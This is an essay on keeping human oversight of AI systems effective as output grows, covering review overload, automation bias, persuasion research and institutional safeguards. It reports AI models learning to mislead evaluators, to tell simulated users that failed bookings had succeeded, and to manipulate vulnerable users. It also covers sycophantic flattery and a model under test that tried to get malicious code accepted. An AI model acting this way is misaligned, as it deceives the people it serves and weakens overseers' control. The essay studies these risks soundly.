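| 5,000 | 1% | 1% | 5% | 40% |

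A reviewer who reads 50 of 5,000 items a day has a 99 percent chance of missing a single disastrous one. Sampling works better against frequent mistakes. If 1 percent of items are bad regardless of volume, the chance of reading at least one bad item in a day falls only from 50 to 40 percent as daily output rises from 100 to 5,000. Over five working days at the higher volume, that chance rises to 92 percent. The reviewer will therefore soon learn that the system makes mistakes, but on an average day 49 or 50 of the 50 bad items will go unread.

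These odds hold only if the reviewer recognises every bad item and the sample is random. A reviewer who misses half of the bad items would catch something on 22 percent of days instead of 40. If the AI system influences which items reach the reviewer, the table no longer applies.

The same overload weakens a principal's real authority in Aghion and Tirole's model. The reviewer can still reject any piece of work, but has no opinion about most of it.

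### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output by the number of merged *pull requests*, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

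The company roughly reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The way the company reviewed code changed a great deal:

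| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Combining these shares with the growth in volume suggests that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

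The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Approving without a comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a good change may not need one. But reviewers with twice as many pull requests, usually longer ones, probably weren't reading them all as closely as before.

The study by He and colleagues could measure how long a pull request took to get through review, but not how many minutes anyone spent reading it. Under the new target, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to final decision. Before the rush, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Overall delays fell, but mainly because more work bypassed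 this kind of review.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. This is a weak measure of quality, because developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. As He and colleagues point out, reversals miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that is becoming harder to maintain. By their estimates, the number of reversals per developer still grew 1.4-fold, but the share fell because all pull requests grew 1.8-fold.

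They also looked for a surge of bug fixes soon after AI-written changes and didn't find one. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but that slower damage is possible. A more direct test would be to plant known bugs and count how many the reviewers catch.

This evidence comes from one company, which gave its developers unlimited AI budgets, but reviewers elsewhere also seem stretched. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183 percent more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier level on pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46 percent on the rest.

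Humans continued to review about 80 percent of ordinary pull requests, so most of the decline was in the depth of review. But for accounts that use automation tools to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter, the share reviewed by humans fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30 percent by 2026. Among projects active throughout the period, it fell to about 40 percent.

### Review inside Anthropic

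Anthropic's engineers face a much larger increase. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. According to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), Claude's share was over 90 percent by September, and the increase was 45-fold.

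Anthropic warned that its eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. But the number of lines matters to a reviewer. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need eight hours a day to read eight times as much at the same speed, and 45 hours a day to read 45 times as much.

Anthropic wrote that human review would become the bottleneck if people couldn't keep up with Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this had already happened. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is useful because human engineers had missed all of those bugs, but about two-thirds would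 still have got through.

AI research and development involves more than code, and Claude "leads" 26 percent of it at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Leading a task means doing most of it from a general request while a human supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a human can do all of this without understanding the result. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

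### Do reviewers catch the errors they see?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people accept something false from the machine, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with AI ratings. They had deliberately made 12 of the 40 AI ratings wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the AI was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent, so even they failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. The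 experiment doesn't show that the AI did more harm than good, because there was no comparison to unaided radiologists.

People resisted bad advice much better in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made an identification themselves before receiving advice. The public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0 percent of cases, and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Answering first may have helped, but the task was too different from reading mammograms for the two experiments to settle this. The study also measured only how often people followed wrong advice, not how often they overlooked what an AI had missed.

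*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. In many of the nine, participants were online workers who had little reason to care about the task. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. The radiologists are an exception, but the survey still suggests that careless participants inflated some of the results.

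The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. A reviewer with a long queue has a similar reason to let something pass. But none of these experiments varied the number of items over months, so they can't show how quickly a reviewer's error rate rises with workload.

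### Can a human reviewer make things worse?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that human oversight can legitimise bad systems. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight they require. An agency can then adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the human who signs off on its decisions and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the proposed form of oversight works.

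Manheim and Homewood call it a "veneer" of oversight when a person's only job is to approve a computer's decision. They want developers to specify which risk the human is supposed to reduce, what the human needs in order to do it, and how the arrangement could fail.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. But people can be aware of the bias and still not resist it, and Bodkin and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify well how much the overseers must understand. The Act also sets no minimum share of decisions that a person must review.

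The rules for most of these systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. An AI system that writes code inside an AI company would usually fall outside the Act's high-risk list anyway.

Green's argument is stronger against laws that assume a human will help than against arrangements that have been tested. One such test involved *default judgments*, in which a court rules against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested how reviewers performed with an AI assistant that cited passages in the case documents. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and the time they spent on each legal requirement fell by over 25 percent. There was no evidence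 that they missed more of what they were meant to find.

This is the kind of evidence Green asks for, but it doesn't solve the problem of volume. If every item takes a quarter less time, a reviewer who used to read 50 a day can read about 67. That wouldn't keep up with a doubling of output, let alone a hundredfold increase.

### Choosing what to read

People can check more work if an AI flags suspicious items, but they then depend on its criteria. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the US programme that helps poorer households buy food, assuming that the AI could not detect some kinds of error. Even when the AI caught every error it could detect, only 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors if officials reviewed flagged cases alone, compared with 27 if they also carried out ordinary reviews. Although these results come from a simulation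 rather than a trial, they are a good argument for having people check some of the items the AI does not flag.

A second AI could instead read everything. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked AI-written drafts against company accounts, looking up one line at a time. It caught none of the defective drafts with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. Each level had only 25 defective drafts, but the differences are large. An AI reviewer is therefore of little use unless it has the time and tools to check properly.

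The experiment counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours of lost time. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, so checking everything saves time if more than 27/600, or 4.5 percent, of drafts are defective. If a missed error instead lost 1,000 hours, full checking would save time at any error rate above 0.045 percent. A reliable AI can make careful checking look wasteful on ordinary work, so whoever sets the review policy has to consider the worst item that might get through as well as the average one.

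In a survey of 2,590 developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 82 percent had personally used AI to help them review code. Most said they checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid, but checking also takes work, and people may overstate how often they do it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose spot checks of people's understanding rather than of code. Auditors would choose an important piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If nobody could, the company would have to stop developing it and pause any release that depended on it until it had fixed the problem. These audits would give employees a reason to keep up with what their AI systems are doing. They might also slow a company down considerably, and nobody has yet shown that passing one means catching more errors.

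### Would a committee do better?

None of the experiments above compares a committee with a single reviewer, so most of what we can say about committees comes from theory. Suppose five people can each read 50 items a day, and each misses half the bad items they read. They have 5,000 items to check, and 50 are bad. If they divide up the reading, they cover 250 items and have a 72 percent chance of catching at least one bad item. If they all read the same 50, the chance is 39 percent.

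Having all five read the same items makes more sense when one decision could do serious harm. If their mistakes are independent, all five would miss a bad item only 3 percent of the time. Their mistakes won't be independent if they all start from the same misleading AI summary, or if each assumes that somebody else has checked. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database, Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm the match separately. Separate confirmation is important because a second person who merely sees that the first has approved may add very little.

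Manheim and Homewood cite research by Cullen and Brennan finding that boards of directors can't carry out control, monitoring and oversight all at once. A board that meets once a month won't approve individual code changes, but it could decide which ones must have a human reviewer and ask for evidence that the reviewers catch errors.

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, warns that adding committees can reduce control by spreading authority across so many bodies that none can act quickly. He gives advisory committees without a veto as an example of symbolic oversight. His paper offers no data. A committee without a veto can still be useful if it makes a problem public, as Meta's Oversight Board has done. But if a company merges thousands of changes a day, an advisory committee will usually be commenting on code that is already running.

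## Can an AI system change what its overseers want?

A reviewer who overlooks a bug still wants code without bugs. But an AI system might also change what the reviewer counts as good work, and more time to read the code wouldn't fix that.

Developers often train a model by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate the model's answers and developers adjust it to produce answers that score higher. The model can raise its score by doing better work, by making bad work look good, or by changing what people approve of. The last is a possible route to capture, and a developer who looks only at the score can't tell which of the three happened.

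### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes the problem mathematically. Standard models of a learning system score every action with one fixed reward function. This paper instead uses a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is a person's current state of mind, including their beliefs, preferences and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

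In their main example, a system decides whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob hates them and would rate being shown one at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. Count doing nothing as 0. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories n times in a row earns

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

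Showing one loses 100, showing two breaks even and showing three gains 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore does best by converting Bob, even though the original Bob would have rated those three steps at −300.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can change only once, and permanently. If the changed person can be kept more satisfied on average than the original, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by causing the change, because a long enough period of approval afterwards outweighs the initial disapproval. A committee that sits for decades could provide a long period of approval, but this matters only if developers train the system to plan that far ahead.

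Making a system plan less far ahead can remove its incentive to change what its overseers want, but it can also create other incentives. For example, clickbait gets a good rating today but reduces trust in the system later, so a system that ignores the future will choose it.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count. All of them had problems:

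| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by converting Bob if it plans three steps ahead |
| The person's at the end | The system gains by converting Bob even in a single step |
| The person's at the start | The system may stop people from changing their minds later |
| What the person would have thought without the system | The system can't help people improve on that, and may still influence them badly |
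| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | The system may be unable to do anything useful |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | The system may choose clickbait |
| One "correct" version of the person's | Somebody has to decide which version is correct |
| Every version's, with each having to prefer the result to inaction | The system may have to do nothing |

Sticking to a person's original wishes can backfire even when it doesn't lock anything in. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will talk him into becoming a poet and then keep him at it.

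The mathematics also can't determine which changes are good. If the example used exercise classes, which Bob dreads until he has tried one, instead of conspiracy theories, the same numbers would describe a change most people would welcome. Defining capture by what a committee would choose with independent information treats that version of the committee as the "correct" one. That seems more defensible for a committee with a written mandate than for Bob, but it still needs an argument.

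These examples show that a system can have an incentive to change people, but not that real systems discover this incentive or could change an experienced committee if they did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could cover a group's combined preferences, but leave this for future work.

### What training on approval has produced

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show that ordinary training on feedback teaches models to mislead people. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid people to judge the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved accuracy. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people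 accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent.

Much of that result may come from mistakes in the setup. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the training had cut the stories so short that, for more than 85 percent of the questions, the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The automated judge that scored the answers didn't see the stories. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could only learn to sound convincing.

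When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the part with human judges. They don't dispute that training on feedback can reward a model for misleading people. Carroll is the researcher who wrote about Bob.

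We may still learn something about committees from the faulty setup, because it resembles a committee that judges an AI system's recommendations without seeing the data behind them. The corrected setup is closer to a committee that can check the recommendations.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model trained on ratings from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, and to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded this. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable, it learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Extra safety training and filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

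The researchers used other language models as the users and chose what those models would reward, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce but not how often it does so. The result is also a reason not to rely on average behaviour, since a system could treat most members of a committee well and still mislead one.

The evidence on flattery involves real people and commercial models. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its users too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did. The study also used posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of these cases.

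They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI. People who talked to a flattering model rated themselves 25 percent higher on being in the right and 10 percent lower on willingness to repair the relationship than people who talked to a less flattering one. They also rated the model's answers 9 percent higher. Flattery therefore changed people's judgement and raised the ratings they gave, the combination that worries Carroll and colleagues.

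But flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favoured, so a flattered committee would be more likely to keep its own mistakes than to adopt the system's goal. It might also get worse at arguing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect in its title among ordinary users over time, and committee members used to an agreeable machine might lose patience with colleagues who disagree. Nobody seems to have tested this on a committee.

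### Eight weeks of hints or one open argument

The best test of slow, hidden influence found very little of it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the same ordinary chatbot but then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

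On a yes-or-no question about the policy, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

Suppose a committee has twelve members, each as easy to sway as the people in the experiment. Covert argument would change 0.12 votes on average, or about one vote in every eight committees. One open conversation with each member would change about 2.5 votes, enough to reverse a 7–5 decision.

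Real committee members should be harder to sway, since they know the subject and hear from colleagues who disagree. But Velez and colleagues find their result reassuring for democracy because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, and that applies less to a committee, which invites such a conversation when it asks an AI system for a recommendation. The policy may also have come up only occasionally in ordinary people's chats, whereas a rate-setting committee's adviser talks about interest rates all the time.

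Open persuasion by AI is now very effective. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in almost 19,000 text conversations. The AI moved people's views on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

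The debaters did not catch up after about eight hours of coaching against the AI that had beaten them. But the AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write about as slowly and briefly as a human. Without these limits, it had answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Speed does seem to increase influence here, but the researchers limited speed and length together, so they can't say how much each matters. The limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasion well.

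False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and how strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which bypasses that inspection. The distinction is sound, but people who get 37 claims in a quarter of an hour won't inspect many of them. A committee with a week and its own staff could inspect far more.

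People may also be less inclined to argue with a machine. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less because they didn't expect to change its mind, and they were persuaded more. Warnings may not help much. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 9 points even when participants knew it would try to persuade them. The reduction was not detectably smaller than without the warning.

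Most of the effect fades, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

How much this fading protects a committee depends on how often it hears the argument. Suppose each conversation adds 12.9 points, and the effect fades by the same proportion each month, reaching 1.9 after ten months. If conversations are ten months apart, the shift just after each one settles at about 15 points. If they are monthly, it settles at about 74. The monthly figure isn't a realistic forecast, because people presumably get used to an argument and most of the fading may happen in the first few weeks. But frequent contact could matter even if a single conversation has little lasting effect. An experiment that repeated the open conversation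 every month for a year would be much more informative about committees than either of these studies.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI could reduce people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that they could increase it. An AI adviser might therefore more easily make a committee doubt its current policy than make it enthusiastic about a new one.

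### When an AI drafts the group's position

An AI system can influence a group by writing the statement its members discuss, even if it doesn't argue for anything. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. Participants write down their opinions, one language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how much people will like them. The participants then criticise a draft and the system revises it.

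*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports on experiments in AI mediation involving 5,734 people in the UK. About 56 percent preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and participants' views converged more than in discussions without a mediator.

The process brought opinions closer together, but we can't tell from that alone which side they moved towards. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that the system included dissenting views instead of appealing only to the majority. This is some evidence against the worry that it would help the larger side win.

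A drafter can have a lot of freedom even if it honestly looks for agreement. Suppose five committee members want to delay a product by 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 weeks, and each will endorse any statement within three weeks of their own view. A majority will endorse any delay from one week to seven. Three weeks and five weeks each get four endorsements, the most possible, so a drafter with a slight preference for an early release can choose three without losing any endorsements. If the members could propose amendments and vote, four weeks would beat both three and five.

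The choice of what to maximise also matters. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's objection that pushing a discussion toward consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own positions. A committee may benefit more from knowing that three of its members think a plan is dangerous than from having a statement everyone can accept.

Tessler and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, suggest that a mediator could instead list what a group agrees and disagrees about, as an agenda for the group's next discussion. This would keep disagreements visible, but it would also give the mediator some of the power that Plott and Levine had over their flying club, because the mediator would choose which questions came next.

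Who takes part could shift the outcome before the drafting starts. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes another study in which people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If the sceptics stay away, the result will lean toward everyone else's views, even if the drafting is fair.

*Habermolt* (2026) explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because participants' attention limits how much a group can discuss. This would save time, but people who no longer read the drafts are unlikely to notice when one moves away from their views.

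The more direct worry is that members will come to believe what an AI has written for them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites research finding that AI assistance can change both what people write and what they believe. To measure this in committees, researchers could give similar groups AI drafters that lean in opposite directions and check whether the groups reach different decisions. The Habermas Machine experiments compared AI drafting with human mediation and with no mediation, so they can't show whether a drafter's leaning affects a group's decisions.

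### Did anyone intend the influence?

A major AI product has already influenced its users in ways nobody intended. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

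The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder reports that some expert testers had raised concerns about the model's style, but the company released it because test results were positive. In effect, OpenAI gave more weight to evidence that users liked the model than to the expert testers' doubts.

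There is good evidence that training on approval can produce flattery by accident, and that flattery changes users' judgement, at least for a while. The evidence that flattery can permanently change what an overseer wants is much weaker. OpenAI's own standards seem not to have changed, since it noticed the flattery and reversed the update within days.

The evidence is strongest for influence that a developer or user intends. It includes the results from Hackenburg and colleagues and a study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which found that models could substantially raise or lower belief in a conspiracy theory, depending on their instructions. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Whoever sets the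 instructions therefore has a lot of control over which way people's beliefs move. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, that models from different developers vary in persuasiveness.

Experimental results may not carry over to ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were superhuman at persuasion in practice, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it with visible success, and he finds no evidence of this. His argument is fair for the general public, who can ignore a campaign, but it is less reassuring about overseers, who have to read what the company sends them.

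There is little evidence of AI systems trying to influence people for their own ends, but the possibility is no longer purely theoretical. In the summer of 2026, a model that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) says that nobody had authorised this and that the model did it to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's October report on the incident identified the model as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and said that no harm resulted.

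That model was trying to get one person to approve one change. Changing what a committee wants would take longer and would benefit only a system whose goals last from one meeting to the next. Williams and colleagues let their models write out private reasoning to look for deliberate planning. Some of the reasoning was consistent with strategic manipulation, but more often the models produced distorted justifications for whatever training had rewarded. A system can therefore learn to influence people without planning to, so finding no plan in its reasoning is weak evidence that it isn't influencing anyone.

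## Which safeguards keep the slower body in charge?

A safeguard has to block the specific way the optimizer is gaining control. Oregon's safety net restrained school superintendents because it changed what happened after voters said no, which giving voters better information would not have done.

### When the overseer says nothing

Under a 1938 American law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960, a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was poor, and kept restarting the 60 days by declaring the application incomplete. By the time the company gave up in March 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. A busier or more timid reviewer could have let thalidomide through by doing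 nothing. Congress then reversed the default, so that a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it.

The same choice arises when a company wants to release an AI model. Suppose a safety committee has 30 days to review each of 100 models. It finishes 60 reviews on time and needs another month for the other 40. Two of the 100 models are dangerous, and they are no more likely than the rest to get a late review. The committee always recognises a dangerous model once it finishes the review. Nobody can undo a release.

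| Average result for 100 models | Silence means release | Silence means halt |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models released | 0.8 | 0 |
| Safe models delayed by a month | 0 | 39.2 |

The default halt therefore delays safe models by 49 months in total for each dangerous release it prevents. If a month's use of a safe model is worth $100 million, the halt is worthwhile when a dangerous release would do more than $4.9 billion of harm. If only one model in 1,000 is dangerous, the harm has to exceed about $100 billion. If the committee finishes more reviews on time, the halt costs less in total, but these thresholds stay the same because the halt also stops fewer dangerous models.

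A company that waits may also fall behind its rivals. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the delay "very substantial in a race" between companies rarely more than a few months apart. A default that applied to every American company would reduce this disadvantage, although foreign companies could still catch up.

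A default halt also gives the company a reason to write clear documents and answer questions quickly, but the company may press for hasty approval.

The FDA came under time pressure after 1992, when it accepted review deadlines in return for fees from drug companies. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. A missed deadline didn't automatically approve the drug, so ruling out automatic approval may not be enough if reviewers still have too little time.

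A default halt works best for models that nobody depends on yet, because an overseer will be reluctant to stop one that a hospital already relies on.

American AI policy still mostly lets companies proceed when the government has not responded. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the June 2026 executive order outlined a workable system but did not make it mandatory. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block models that present an unacceptable risk. That would increase its power, but unless the law also makes companies wait for an answer, an overloaded agency would still let models through by default.

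### Auditors the company doesn't choose

The best evidence for independent information comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe an experiment with 473 of these factories. For a randomly chosen group of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements.

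Auditors under the usual system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Several things changed at once in the experiment, so it is hard to say which mattered most, but the results show that auditors' honesty can depend heavily on who picks and pays them.

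METR doesn't take Anthropic's money, but it still needs the company's invitation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law that would put outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, so a company couldn't avoid scrutiny by refusing to invite evaluators. To copy the Gujarat system, the law would also need to have someone other than the company choose the evaluators, pay them from a common fund and arrange for a second team to repeat some of the tests.

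Governments have a similar problem with their own forecasts. In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), Jeffrey Frankel examined 33 countries and found that official forecasts of growth and budgets were too optimistic on average. Chile, whose government has to use estimates of long-run growth and copper prices from panels of outside experts, did better. Other countries have set up *fiscal councils*, independent bodies that produce or check the government's forecasts. Countries with councils tend to have more accurate forecasts, though this may be partly because careful governments are more willing to create them.

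A government can also bypass its fiscal council. In September 2022, the British government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from its council, the Office for Budget Responsibility. Government bond prices fell sharply, and the government reversed most of the cuts within a month. Under a 2024 law, the council can publish its own assessment if a government does this again. Bond investors can punish a government within hours, but AI companies face no comparable reaction if they withhold a risk report, unless their customers or investors care.

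Independent accident investigators can find fault with decisions that a regulator may not want to question. In 1974 Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, fully independent of the Department of Transportation. The NTSB can't make rules, but it can criticise a design that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved. In September 2019, it recommended that the FAA make Boeing reconsider its assumptions about how pilots would respond to several alarms at once on the 737 MAX.

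Nobody has run a good test of how many accidents investigators such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) prevent. Flying has become much safer, but better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed. Investigators arrive after the damage, so they are more useful for AI failures that are survivable and leave a record. An AI version of the NTSB would need companies to preserve their logs and hand them over without first deciding which parts are relevant.

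Even complete records may not help an overseer who can't understand the system. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six arrangements for governing AI, from courts that use simple statistical tools to voluntary commitments by leading AI companies. The FDA's regulation of AI medical devices gets the best rating for accountability. FDA reviewers can still assess most of these devices, and the agency can order recalls. Rost thinks disclosure becomes less useful for more capable systems, partly because recent models can recognise tests and change their behaviour. The ratings are one analyst's judgement. The most capable systems in the sample also have some of the weakest institutions, so Rost can't tell whether the capability or the weak institutions cause the trouble.

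### Fire alarms and police patrols

An overseer with too much to watch can wait for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called this *fire-alarm* oversight and contrasted it with *police patrols*, where legislators or their staff examine a sample of an agency's work. They disagreed with critics who thought Congress had neglected its agencies, arguing that it had sensibly left the search for problems to citizens and interest groups, who bear most of the burden and complain about things that voters care about.

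This was mainly an argument about what legislators prefer. Benjamin Olken tested a separate question, whether complaints catch as much wrongdoing as inspections, in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) reports that raising the chance of a government audit from 4 to 100 percent reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. Inviting more villagers to meetings where officials had to account for the money had little effect on average. Villagers could notice missing wages, which were owed to them, more easily than missing gravel.

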